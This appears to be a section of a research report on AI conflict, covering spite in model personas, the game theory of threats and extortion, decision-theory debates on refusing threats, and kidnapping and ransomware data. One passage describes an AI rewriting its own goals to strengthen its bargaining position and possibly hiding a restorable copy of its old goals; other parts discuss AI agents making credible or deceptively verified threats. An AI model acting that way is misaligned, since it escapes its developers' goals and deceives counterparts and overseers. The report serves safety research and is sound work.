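Human psychology lends this some support. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* pointed to research by Moshagen and others, in which spite, sadism, psychopathy and similar traits tend to occur in the same people. If these traits also cluster in AI systems, a test for one could help detect the others, and a remedy for one might reduce them all. Nobody has shown that the human pattern holds in models trained mainly by reinforcement learning, which leading developers now rely on heavily, and according to the agenda itself, the persona account probably fits such training less well.

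The group's earlier experiments measured tendencies that might cause suffering through conflict. Under its new agenda, the group wants to learn how such tendencies arise and how to steer them. The agenda also covers systems that would cause suffering without any dispute, so spite, sadism and punitiveness are now central. Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025) argue in *A Case for Model Persona Research* that preventing malicious personas would probably reduce the risks of both human extinction and vast suffering.

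During the first half of 2026 the group mostly studied how to make models learn some traits from their training data and not others, the subject of the inoculation work. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), it has since decided to concentrate on malevolent personas and plans to publish a revised agenda. This brings its experiments closer to its original concern, although the methods it has built so far are general and apply to flattery as much as to cruelty.

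### Why some punishment is worth keeping

An AI system that never retaliated would be easy to exploit. Suppose that a partner can gain 20 by cheating, and that the victim can then destroy 30 of the cheat's property at a cost of 6 to itself. A selfish victim gains nothing by paying the 6 after being cheated, so a partner who foresees this will cheat. A vengeful victim with s above 0.2 would pay, which deters the partner, so the punishment never happens. The theorems on conditional commitments rely on the same kind of deterrence.

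Removing spite could also weaken a party's bargaining position. With even odds and costs of 0.1, a selfish A will accept as little as 0.4 of the prize. If A has s = 0.5, it will accept no less than 0.467, so a selfish B that makes the only offer must give it more. Macé and colleagues take this seriously because the system that loses out might share human values. They expect the effect to be small, because rivals often won't know how spiteful a system is, or will have fixed their own policies beforehand. They think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm.

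The case for punishment gives weaker support to vengefulness, because an agent that can bind itself to retaliate doesn't need to want revenge. It can choose a penalty just large enough to deter and drop it when the other side makes amends. A vengeful agent may keep punishing even after amends, and it will punish just as readily when it has misread the situation, as the agents in the coin game did when they mistook a different idea of fairness for cheating. If both sides were vengeful and each thought the other had started the conflict, both would have a high s, and the range of possible deals would narrow just when they most needed a deal.

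Developers would therefore want to remove an agent's desire to harm but keep its ability to deter. The two are hard to tell apart from behavior, because an agent that keeps its word will carry out a threatened punishment even when this no longer does any good. One way to distinguish them is to let the agent choose in advance between two penalties that would deter equally well. An agent that cares only about deterrence has no reason to prefer the one that hurts the offender more. Macé and colleagues list tests for spite as future work.

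## How threats and extortion work

To deter cheating without being vengeful, a party has to convince others that it will carry out a punishment even when doing so would only leave it worse off. Every threat has the same problem. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on threats between powerful agents, gives an example. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500 to press. She says she will press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

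A threat has three parts: a demand (here $1,000), a harm to the target (the loss of Bob's $10,000) and a cost to the threatener (Alice's $500).

| | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice does nothing | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |

Both sides do worse in the last row than in the other two, so a carried-out threat is a costly conflict, like a war.

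### Warnings, offers and refusals to trade

Suppose a factory pollutes a river because cleaning up is expensive, and tells the town downstream that it will continue. This is a warning, because the factory has its own reason to pollute. If it proposes to clean up for a fee, it is making an offer. But if it installs a dirty pipe it has no use for, just to make the town pay for its removal, it is making a threat, even though the town sees the same dirty water in each case.

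An offer promises a benefit, whereas a threat promises harm. Slantchev's lecture *Credible Commitments* points out that a promise has to be carried out when it succeeds, but a threat only when it fails, so a threat that always worked would require almost nothing of its maker. Refusing to trade also differs from making a threat. A baker who won't hand over bread without payment leaves the customer no worse off than if the bakery didn't exist.

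These distinctions depend on a baseline, meaning what would have happened otherwise. Slantchev counts cutting off North Korea's economic aid as a punishment. Ending the aid over a refused demand is a threat if the donor would otherwise have kept sending it for its own reasons, but a refusal to trade if the donor only ever sent it in return for concessions. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests taking as the baseline whatever a party would do if it were only pursuing its own interests. This works for the factory but gives odd results elsewhere. A selfish bystander would walk past an accident, so by this test a law that punishes people for not helping counts as extortion. The essay suggests that people accept such laws, and proportionate retaliation, because most of them gain from living under those rules, whereas most would lose if extortion were a general practice.

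Extortion means using a threat to take something the threatener has no claim to. A creditor who threatens to sue over an unpaid debt is making a threat, but not an extortionate one. Two AI agents with different standards of fairness might each classify the other's demand as extortion.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a threat that an AI agent might receive on its principal's behalf. A competitor announces that unless the principal leaves the local market, it will spend $100 on advertisements attacking the principal's business. This is a threat because the competitor would have no interest in running the advertisements except to make the principal leave. If they would pay for themselves by winning customers, running them would be ordinary competition.

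### Deterrence and compellence

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which uses threats to stop another party from acting, from compellence, which uses threats to make it act or undo what it has done. A target can comply with a deterrent threat by doing nothing, but complying with a compellent threat requires it to give something up.

Most scholars think compellence is harder than deterrence. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) collects four explanations. Schelling thought compellent threats were less believable because the threatener has to make the first move. Posen argued that giving in to a compellent threat invites further demands, while complying with a deterrent threat does not. Art thought compellence humiliates the target more. Psychologists add that people try harder to keep what they have than to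 make equivalent gains.

The distinction between deterrence and compellence also depends on a baseline. In the 1950s the United States threatened China to protect Taiwan. Americans saw this as deterrence, but the political scientists Lebow and Stein argued that from Beijing's side it was compellence, because it forced China to accept the division of the country. Sechser avoids the dispute by treating a threat as compellence only if it demands a change in the material situation. By this rule, a state that seizes an island and then warns its neighbour not to retake it is practising deterrence. A state can therefore sometimes avoid compellence, which is harder, by taking what it wants first.

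### Why a one-off threat should fail

If Bob refuses to pay, pressing the button would reduce Alice's $10,000 to $9,500 without getting her the $1,000. If she cares only about her own money, and nobody she will deal with later is watching, she won't press it. Bob can work this out in advance, so he refuses. Alice can predict his refusal, so she has no reason to make the threat.

The game has an equilibrium in which Bob pays. If he expects Alice to press the button when he refuses, paying is his best choice, and Alice never has to show whether she would have pressed it. Game theorists usually reject this equilibrium because it relies on a threat that Alice would not carry out if Bob refused.

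Spite can make the threat credible, as it did for the cheated victim in the last section. Alice will press the button if her spite s is above 0.05, because she gives up $500 to destroy $10,000. In the earlier war example, mutual spite of 0.05 would narrow the bargaining range only from 0.2 to about 0.18, so a level of spite that hardly affects ordinary bargaining can make a threat credible.

### Critical risk

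Bob might pay even if he isn't sure that Alice will press the button. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), given as a lecture in 1959, describes a game in which the victim can comply or resist, and the threatener can punish a refusal or accept it. The victim's critical risk is the highest chance of punishment at which it would still resist.

Suppose the target loses 10 if it complies and 100 if it is punished. If the chance of punishment is q, resisting loses it 100q on average, so it should comply once q is above 10%. In general, this threshold, the critical risk, is the loss from complying divided by the loss from punishment. Bob's is also 10%, since he would lose $1,000 by complying and $10,000 if punished.

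| Situation | Cost of complying | Cost of punishment | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case above | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| The threatener demands five times as much | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| The threatened harm is ten times as large | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Giving in would lead to two more demands of 10 | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| The target feels the loss of what it hands over twice as strongly | 20 | 100 | 20% |

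The last two rows quantify Posen's argument and the psychologists' explanation of why compellence is hard. The third row shows why a threatener may threaten a harm far larger than its demand. But carrying out a larger harm usually hurts the threatener more too, which makes the threat harder to believe.

The target must also expect that complying will spare it. If it sees a 5% chance of punishment even after it complies, it should yield only if refusing carries a risk above 15%. Sechser notes that in July 1914 Austria made demands it hoped Serbia would reject, so that it would have a reason for war. A target that suspects such a motive has little to gain by complying.

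Real parties have to estimate the payoffs and the risks, so Ellsberg called successful blackmail an art that logic could not settle. He became more doubtful after the Vietnam War. In *Coercive Diplomacy*, he wrote that American policymakers seemed to have shared some of the models' unrealistic assumptions, which helped explain why they adopted an unpromising policy. He considered the models' relevance to other crises "limited and suspect" because of the complexities they left out.

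### Making a threat credible

Ellsberg listed four ways threateners can make a threat credible: irrevocably committing to carry it out, staking something they would lose by backing down, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational for them, and appearing irrational or, like Hitler, actually being irrational.

Alice could use a forfeit, depositing $600 with somebody who will keep it if Bob refuses and she fails to press the button. After a refusal, she would have $9,500 if she pressed it and $9,400 if she didn't, so she would press it. Bob knows this, so he should pay. Human threateners can rarely arrange this openly because, as Clifton notes, the law typically doesn't let people ask to be locked up if they fail to carry out a threat.

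If Alice commits herself to the threat, she gains $1,000 if Bob pays but loses $500 if he refuses, so the threat is worth making only if she thinks he is more than 33% likely to pay. Bob can raise this threshold with a counterthreat. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, he also has a button, which would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to retaliate, carrying out her threat costs Alice $2,500, and she needs to think he is more than 71% likely to pay. His counterthreat has the same credibility problem as her threat, although the essay suggests that people find it easier to commit themselves to retaliation than to extortion. Bob could also adopt a policy of refusing all threats, which the next section examines.

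Reputation can also make a threat credible. If Alice expects to threaten other people later, pressing the button costs her $500 now but may persuade one of them to pay $1,000. This fails if everyone knows who the last target will be. That target can safely refuse, because Alice gains nothing by punishing them. Since punishing the second-to-last target won't change what the last one does, the second-to-last can safely refuse too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. Game theorists call this the chain-store paradox. In practice, reputation can still work because nobody usually knows which target will be last, or whether the threatener might press the button out of spite.

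Bob has a reputation too. If others learn that he pays, they may threaten him as well, so giving in may cost him far more than $1,000. Alice may also lose trading partners who hear what she did. *Factors of extortion scenarios* tentatively suggests that these effects hurt the threatener overall in most cases, though a criminal gang may gain respect by carrying out its threats.

Alice could also delegate by giving the button to an agent who will press it after a refusal, whether because of instructions or because the agent enjoys doing harm. Alice cannot call the agent back, so she cannot reconsider.

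Schelling proposed the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which the threatener starts something dangerous that it does not fully control and stops only when the target complies. Suppose that a military alert carries a 2% chance of accidental war each day, that the target would lose 100 in a war and the threatener 50, and that the disputed prize is worth 10 to each. A target that expects the alert to last six days faces a risk of about 11%, which is above its critical risk, so it should give in at once. The threatener's expected loss from a six-day alert is 5.7, less than the 10 it hopes to gain, so it might run this risk even though it would never deliberately start a war and lose 50 to win 10.

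A side can make a threat even if it has as much to lose as its target, or more. Schelling's example, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff*, is pedestrians who walk out against a red light and make trucks stop. But leaders of states seem reluctant to make threats this way. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) argue in *Standoffs* that leaders would rather keep control of a crisis than give it up.

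### What changes for software agents

AI makes delegation easy, since deploying an AI agent to bargain is already delegation, but the target still needs to know whether the principal can step in and stop the agent. Forfeits may become easier too, because a program could hold Alice's deposit and apply a fixed rule whether or not the contract is lawful. An agent that can rewrite itself can build in a commitment directly, but it then has to prove that the code it shows is the code that controls its behavior, a problem that also affects inspection.

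Software can also carry out a threat with an exact probability. Suppose a program controls Alice's button and presses it 12% of the time after a refusal. Bob then expects to lose $1,200 by refusing, so he should pay. A refusal costs Alice only $60 on average instead of $500, so the threat is worth making if she thinks Bob is more than about 6% likely to pay. Unlike Schelling's version, this doesn't require anyone to lose control. But Bob must be able to verify the 12%, because Alice would prefer a program that appeared to have that chance of pressing the button but never did. If such verification became common, threats could become much cheaper to make.

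Reputation could have a strong or weak influence on threats between AI systems. Copies of one model tend to behave alike, so if one carried out a threat, that would be evidence about the others. But a threatener could abandon an account with a bad record and open another, or a developer could replace the model, and past behavior would then be a weaker guide.

Better prediction doesn't clearly favour either the threatener or the target. If Alice and Bob can read each other's code, Alice may see that Bob never pays and give up, or Bob may see that Alice will carry out her threat and pay. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious solution even when both agents can simulate each other perfectly. It also mentions an argument that an AI system able to predict people, but opaque to them, would be at a disadvantage, because people could make commitments that the system would recognise, while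 it could not show them its own.

### Extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

When two parties deal with each other many times, one can extort the other without announcing a threat. In the usual version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Press and Dyson (2012) proved in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that a simple strategy can force an opponent to accept an unfair share when the game is repeated. Researchers had generally assumed that this was impossible.

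The strategies Press and Dyson found for the repeated prisoner's dilemma need to remember only the previous round. A player sets four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible result of that round. Press and Dyson showed that certain choices of these probabilities force the two players' long-run average scores to satisfy a fixed linear equation, whatever the opponent does. They called these zero-determinant strategies, after a step in the proof. Some of them fix the opponent's average score at a chosen value. The extortionate ones guarantee that the player's gain over 1, the score for mutual defection, is a fixed multiple, called the extortion factor, of the opponent's gain.

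One strategy with an extortion factor of 3 cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after only it cooperated, 7/26 after only it defected, and 0 after both defected. Against a target that always cooperates, it cooperates in 7 out of 11 rounds in the long run. The extortioner averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73, and the target averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 0)/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. Their gains over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 are 2.73 and 0.91, a ratio of 3. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) reports general formulas by which a factor of 10 would give the extortioner about 4.13 and the target about 1.31.

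The target would get only 1 point by always defecting, so if it keeps adjusting its play to raise its score, it ends up cooperating fully. Each point it gains along the way brings the extortioner three.

Extortion in the iterated prisoner's dilemma works like a threat that is credible because the extortioner follows a fixed rule. The extortioner demands that the target cooperate while the extortioner defects four times in eleven, and it punishes refusal with mutual defection. But the punishment lowers the extortioner's payoff by 2.73 a round and the target's by only 0.91. *A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2020) argues that a target that understands this can refuse to cooperate until the extortioner adopts fairer terms. The game then resembles the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes a split and both get nothing if the other rejects it. Which side wins depends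 on who can convince the other that its strategy will not change.

Experiments with people have given conflicting results. According to *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015), the only earlier published laboratory test appeared to refute Press and Dyson's theory. The 2015 study reached the opposite conclusion, that extortion outperforms generosity.

### Why extortion does poorly in evolving populations

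Extortioners do badly against each other. They never cooperate after mutual defection, so once both defect, they keep defecting and each averages 1. In a population made up almost entirely of extortioners with a factor of 3, a newcomer that always cooperated would average 1.91 and spread.

Adami and Hintze also tested a zero-determinant strategy that holds its opponent's average score at 2. They played it against Pavlov, a strategy that repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. The zero-determinant strategy won every direct match, by about 2.45 to 2. But Pavlov players average 3 with each other, and they drove their rivals to extinction whatever the starting proportions. When Adami and Hintze let the strategies mutate, the zero-determinant strategy evolved into a generous cooperator.

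In *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found that extortion was never the most common strategy in large populations but could help cooperation get started. Against constant defectors, extortioners do as well as other defectors do, so they can drift into a population of defectors. Once defectors are rare, Pavlov players take over.

Extortion can last under some conditions, several of which could apply to AI systems. In very small populations (about ten or fewer in simulations by Hilbe and colleagues), beating a rival matters more than scoring well. The same is true when developers select agents by rank. A world with a few dominant AI systems might be more like a very small population than a large one.

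Extortion can also last between two separate populations if one adapts more slowly. In a simulation of host organisms and the microbes living inside them, the hosts evolved more slowly and ended up with over 90% of the surplus, because the microbes kept adjusting to the hosts' terms. The extortioner has to resist the temptation to always defect once its targets always cooperate. An AI agent whose developer had fixed its bargaining policy might have this advantage over counterparts that kept learning.

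Extortioners do better if they can recognise and cooperate with each other. In one of Adami and Hintze's examples, zero-determinant players with this ability beat constant defectors if they start as more than 20% of the population. Adami and Hintze expected the advantage to be short-lived, because opponents would evolve ways to defeat the recognition. Copies of one AI model might recognise each other more reliably.

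These results depend on which opponents a strategy meets. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, compared 195 strategies in thousands of computer tournaments and found that none did well in every kind of tournament.

### How often states give in

Sechser's dataset covers 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a material change from another and threatened force. The target complied fully in 87 of them, or 41.4%. When Sechser and Fuhrmann counted only cases in which the target complied fully without the threatener having to use force, the success rate fell to just over 30%.

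Threats accompanied by a show of force, such as mobilising troops, succeeded in 50% of cases, compared with 12.5% for other threats. The theory of costly signals predicts this difference, although states may also mobilise more readily when they care more about the outcome. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, a study of American presidents' threats since 1970 based on more than 124,000 archival documents, casts doubt on the standard accounts of costly signals and reputation.

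Military strength did not seem to help. Challengers that spent more on their armed forces than the target succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 60% for those that spent less. Sechser suggests that targets have more reason to resist a powerful challenger because they worry more about what giving in would do to their reputation. Nuclear weapons didn't help either. Sechser and Fuhrmann found a success rate of 20% for challengers with nuclear weapons and 32% for those without, although few of the nuclear-armed challengers made nuclear threats. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) found only ten compellent threats since 1945 that involved nuclear weapons, and judged about 30% of them successful.

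None of these figures gives the chance that a threat picked at random would work, because states choose when to make threats and when to resist them. Downes and Glaser point out that a target that doubts its own resolve may concede before a crisis reaches explicit threats, which leaves the more determined targets in the data. Threateners probably also avoid threats they expect to fail, which would push the success rate up.

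Comparing these rates with those for deterrence is harder still, because some of the most important deterrent threats work without anyone stating them, and when they succeed there is no incident for a researcher to count. Downes and Glaser nevertheless cite earlier studies as evidence that deterrence succeeds more often.

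## Policies of refusing to give in to threats

If Alice knows that Bob never pays, she gains nothing by threatening him and may lose $500, so she has no reason to do it. A target may therefore avoid threats if others know that it refuses them. How often it has to refuse depends on how much the threatener would gain if the threat succeeded and lose if it failed.

Suppose a threatener demands 10 and has bound itself to carry out the harm if the target refuses, losing 5 itself when it does. If the target refuses with probability r, the threatener gets 10(1 − r) − 5r on average, which is negative when r is above two thirds. In general, the threatener loses on average if the target refuses with probability greater than D/(D + E), where D is the demand and E is what the threatener loses by carrying out the threat. The last column below shows the average loss to a target that refuses at exactly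 that rate and is threatened anyway with a harm of 100.

| Situation | Demand | Cost of carrying out the threat | Refusal rate needed | Target's average loss per threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case above | 10 | 5 | 67% | 70 |
| The target is sure to retaliate, costing the threatener 20 more | 10 | 25 | 29% | 36 |
| Software makes the threat cheap to carry out | 10 | 0.5 | 95% | 96 |
| The threatener demands five times as much | 50 | 5 | 91% | 95 |

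Threats are hardest to deter when the threatener loses little if they fail. A threatener that can quietly drop its threat after a refusal loses nothing by trying, so any chance of payment makes the threat worth making.

Always refusing threats can be a better policy than always giving in, even though refusing looks irrational once a credible threat has arrived, when the target loses 10 by giving in and 100 by refusing. Suppose a target that always gives in would receive ten threats a year and lose 100 in total. A target that always refuses loses 100 for each threat that is carried out, so it does better if it receives fewer than one a year. The policy of refusing therefore has to prevent more than nine in ten threats. The largest share that can remain, one tenth, is the critical risk from the last section, applied to a policy instead of a single decision.

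### The decision-theory dispute

Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent can follow a policy of refusing to give in to threats once it has been threatened. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a blackmailer with information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She has a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within a day, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts people perfectly and starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. The victim then receives her blackmail letter.

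Under causal decision theory, the standard view among economists, an agent picks the act with the best effects, holding fixed everything the act cannot influence. The program is already running, so the agent would lose $1,000 by paying and $1,000,000 by refusing, and it pays. Under evidential decision theory, an agent picks the act that would be the best news to learn of. This agent also pays, because the letter has already come. The blackmailer can predict that both agents will pay, so she threatens both.

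Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, treats a choice as the output of a procedure, which other people may also have worked out. If the agent's procedure outputs "refuse", the blackmailer will have predicted that and not sent the letter, unless he made a mistake. The agent therefore compares losing $1,000 with not being blackmailed, and refuses.

Suppose she wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average, less than the $1,000 cost of paying, so the functional agent refuses even with the letter in its hand, and loses $1,000,000. If the error rate is above 0.1%, it pays. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which it would pay, which is probably a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110.)

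Updateless reasoning can also lead an agent to refuse threats. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looked best before it learned anything about its situation, and keeps to it afterwards. Even after receiving a threat, it gives that case only the weight it had at the start. Its choice therefore depends on its starting beliefs. If it began by expecting most threateners to ignore its policy, it may settle on giving in, and later evidence that threateners do respond won't change that choice unless the policy allowed for it.

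An agent that follows causal decision theory would also prefer to be the kind of agent that refuses to give in to threats. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it would pay for the chance to bind itself in advance, and they argue that if binding oneself is rational, so is acting as if one had. Some causal decision theorists reply that it can be rational to make oneself do something that will be irrational at the time. On this view, the agent holding the letter should pay, although it would have been better off if it were the kind of agent that refuses.

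Schwarz refereed the paper on functional decision theory for a philosophy journal, and in *On Functional Decision Theory* he explains why he rejects the theory. According to *Reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, he calls this kind of recommendation "insane", and the two camps have reached an impasse. The post suggests reading functional decision theory as advice about commitments. This would remove much of the practical disagreement, since an agent that follows causal decision theory will also refuse to give in if it can commit itself in time or cares about its reputation. The disagreement would remain for an agent that never had a chance to commit itself and faces somebody who can predict it.

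### Changing one's own goals

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an AI system could have good reason to bind itself by changing what it wants. An agent normally protects its goals. A system that wants paperclips would reject a switch to wanting thumbtacks because fewer paperclips would result. But if blackmailers can see its goals, changing them could help it get more paperclips. In the running example, a system that loses 10 by paying and 100 by refusing could give itself an extra aversion to paying worth more than 90. It would then refuse even a threat it fully believed, and blackmailers who saw the change would probably leave it alone.

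Miller and colleagues give three conditions for a system to change its own goals. It must expect the change to serve its old goals better, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe its goals at least partly. A system far more powerful than everyone else fails the second condition, so it would keep its goals. Whether a system changes its goals therefore depends on both its intelligence and its surroundings. This conflicts with the strong orthogonality thesis, which holds that in any environment almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

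The change might also protect a system against Pascal's mugging, where someone threatens a harm so vast that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it seems worth paying to avoid. A system could disregard harms that improbable.

A system would find it hard to prove that it had changed its goals, because it would benefit even more if others falsely believed it had. They would therefore have to look for a hidden copy of the old goals that could restore itself later. Miller and colleagues expect AI systems to put effort into making such changes believable. Developers have their own reason to worry, because a system that rewrites its goals to improve its bargaining position has moved away from the goals they gave it.

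### Giving in some of the time

A flat refusal is wasteful when the other side has made an honest mistake or has a slightly different idea of what is fair. Yudkowsky's *Ultimatum Game* suggests a graded rule. In this game, a proposer offers a responder a split of $10, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. Suppose the responder thinks an even split is fair and the proposer tries to keep $6. The responder should accept with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then averages just under $5 and would have done slightly better by offering half. If the proposer tries to keep $7, the probability should be just under 5/7. The responder only needs to refuse often enough to cancel the proposer's extra profit.

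Yudkowsky sets the probability of accepting an offer of q at (5/(10 − q)) to the power 1.01, so that the proposer's average payoff falls slightly as the offer gets worse. The table compares these probabilities with how often people accepted offers in one laboratory study he cites.

| Offer to the responder | The rule accepts | Proposer's average under the rule | People accepted | Proposer's average against people |
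|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | 20% | $1.80 |

People punish low offers much more harshly than the rule does. Yudkowsky thinks this may make sense if some responders are pushovers. Suppose most responders have a 70% chance of accepting $3, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average, but a few have a 90% chance, which gives $6.30. If more than one in fourteen responders are pushovers, offering $3 pays better than offering $5, and the others have to reject low offers more often to make up for them. Norms also differ between places. In an experiment described in CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers rejected offers of 30%.

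Language models vary too. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, found that models' choices depended on the stakes and on whether the opponent was a person or an AI. According to BFI's summary of the study, *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (2026), models sometimes accepted minimal amounts, as the causal theory recommends, and sometimes rejected low offers, as people do. A developer that leaves this to chance doesn't know whether its model will accept or reject a low offer.

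The graded rule extends to threats. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) uses a game of Chicken in which a driver who holds firm gets 5 if the other swerves, each loses 100 in a crash, and the fair result, settled by a coin toss, is worth 2 to each. A driver facing someone who is bound to hold firm can swerve 97% of the time, because the opponent then averages 1.85, less than the fair 2. For the threat at the start of this section, where the fair result is no threat at all, the same calculation allows the target to give in just under a third of the time, which is the refusal threshold again. The more carrying out a threat would hurt the threatener, the more often the target can give in.

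Samin's approach is more lenient than Yudkowsky's first version of the idea, in his 2013 post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. In that version, an agent accepts less than its fair share only if the other side also does worse than it would have under the fair deal. If the fair deal gives each side 12, the agent turns down a deal worth 11 to itself and 13 to the other side, but may take one worth 10 to itself and 11 to the other side. Yudkowsky noted that this rules out giving in to blackmail.

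The graded rule is vulnerable to second offers. A proposer could ask for $9, which the responder accepts five times in nine, and offer an even split whenever the responder refuses. The proposer would average about $7.20. The responder can prevent this by refusing all further dealings, but it would then lose good deals when the proposer has a legitimate reason to come back with a better offer.

### Where refusal breaks down

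A threatener may commit to carrying out its threat before it learns the target's policy. Samin argues that the target should respond exactly as it would otherwise, because yielding more often to whoever committed first would encourage everyone to commit early. A commenter on Samin's post objected that the threatener can reason in the same way. Taking the target's policy into account would reward refusal, so the threatener should ignore that policy and carry out its threat regardless. If both sides reason like this, the target refuses and the threat is carried out. Yudkowsky concedes in *Ultimatum Game* that two agents of the kind he favours seem to fall into "precommitment warfare", and that nobody has derived a formal solution.

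The symmetry might break because targets could band together, for instance, or because a threatener that meets a firm target can often look for a softer one, while the target can't choose who threatens it. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni expects smart agents mostly to avoid catastrophic conflict but considers the usual arguments for this overconfident. Greater transparency probably wouldn't settle the matter. Clifton observes that it lets rivals notice each other's commitments before they clash, but also makes commitments more useful, because a commitment can influence only rivals who can see it.

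A target's refusal also protects it only if threateners can tell that it will refuse. Suppose half of all targets pay and the threatener can't tell which ones. The threatener gains an average of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 per threat, so it threatens everyone, and the targets that refuse suffer the full harm. If more than two thirds refused, the threats would stop for everyone, including those who would have paid, so each target would prefer to leave the refusing to others.

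Graded policies are especially hard to verify. In *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an employee describes telling his boss in advance how likely he was to stay in his job after each possible performance rating, from 100% after the best to 50% after the worst. He got an average rating, which meant a 90% chance of staying, and rolled a ten-sided die to decide. The result was to stay, but his boss didn't watch the roll. The employee had offered to fix the random number beforehand in a way the company could check, but the company didn't think that was necessary.

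Some threateners want to do the harm anyway. The spite that made Alice's threat credible also means that she loses nothing when her target refuses, so no refusal rate would deter her. A threatener that gains a fearsome reputation from carrying out its threats is similarly hard to deter.

Policies of refusing to give in to threats depend on what counts as a threat. A bank that says it will repossess a house unless the owner pays the mortgage has its own reasons to do so, so a homeowner who ignores the bank in order to discourage threats will lose the house. Raiders who could and would take half of a village's harvest by force are also acting in their own interest when they demand it. If the villagers refuse only demands that the other side would have no independent reason to enforce, they must pay the raiders, which gives anyone who wants payment a reason to become more like them. Samin would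 also refuse if somebody had shaped the threatener to have those motives, but to apply this rule the target would need to know the threatener's history.

Miller and colleagues raise the same difficulty for the design of AI systems. A player who will accept no less than $80 of $100 looks like a blackmailer and one who asks for $50 doesn't, but it is hard to say where blackmail begins. An AI system with a crude aversion to blackmail might refuse to pay for a coffee, or to buy off an enemy it would like as an ally.

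The party that sets the policy may not be the one that suffers when it fails. A government that refuses a kidnapper risks the hostage's life, and an AI agent that refuses a threat risks its principal's business. Samin advises never giving in when the other side's payoffs are unknown. This advice is sound for small harms and frequent threats, but for a single irreversible harm it depends almost entirely on the policy deterring the threat.

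### Kidnappers and ransomware gangs

The United States and Britain officially refuse to pay terrorists for hostages, while several European governments have reportedly paid. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers*, compared groups of countries by how often they made concessions and estimated that successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013. The direction of this effect fits the theory that giving in to threats encourages more of them. But payments are usually secret, so researchers have to rely on press reports, and kidnapping may have been rising for other reasons in the places where governments paid.

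*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, a 2017 study by New America, an American think tank, found less support for refusing to pay. Of the hostages held by jihadist groups, 81% of those from the European Union went free, compared with 25% of the Americans. Citizens of countries that paid did not seem to be kidnapped at disproportionate rates, but the study lacks data on how many citizens of each country the kidnappers could reach, which it would need to compare rates properly. Some groups also killed Americans for propaganda, and refusing to pay does not deter such groups. Together, the two studies give stronger evidence that refusing harms the hostage than that it protects future travellers.

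Kidnappers often can't know in advance who will pay. They may seize whichever foreigner they find and learn their nationality afterwards, and a family or employer sometimes pays when the government won't.

Ransomware gangs lock or steal a victim's files and demand money. Coveware, which negotiates with the gangs for victims, reported that 85% of its clients paid in early 2019 and 25% in the last quarter of 2024. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, estimated that total ransomware payments fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024. Yet the gangs' websites listed more victims in 2024 than in any previous year.

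The formula at the start of this section helps explain why the attacks continued. A gang loses almost nothing by withholding a key or publishing stolen files, so once it has broken in, a demand is worth making unless nearly all victims refuse. The remaining deterrent is the cost of the break-in. Coveware put the average payment in that quarter at about $554,000, so with one in four victims paying, an attack would bring in about $138,000 on average and would be worthwhile for any gang that could carry it out for less.

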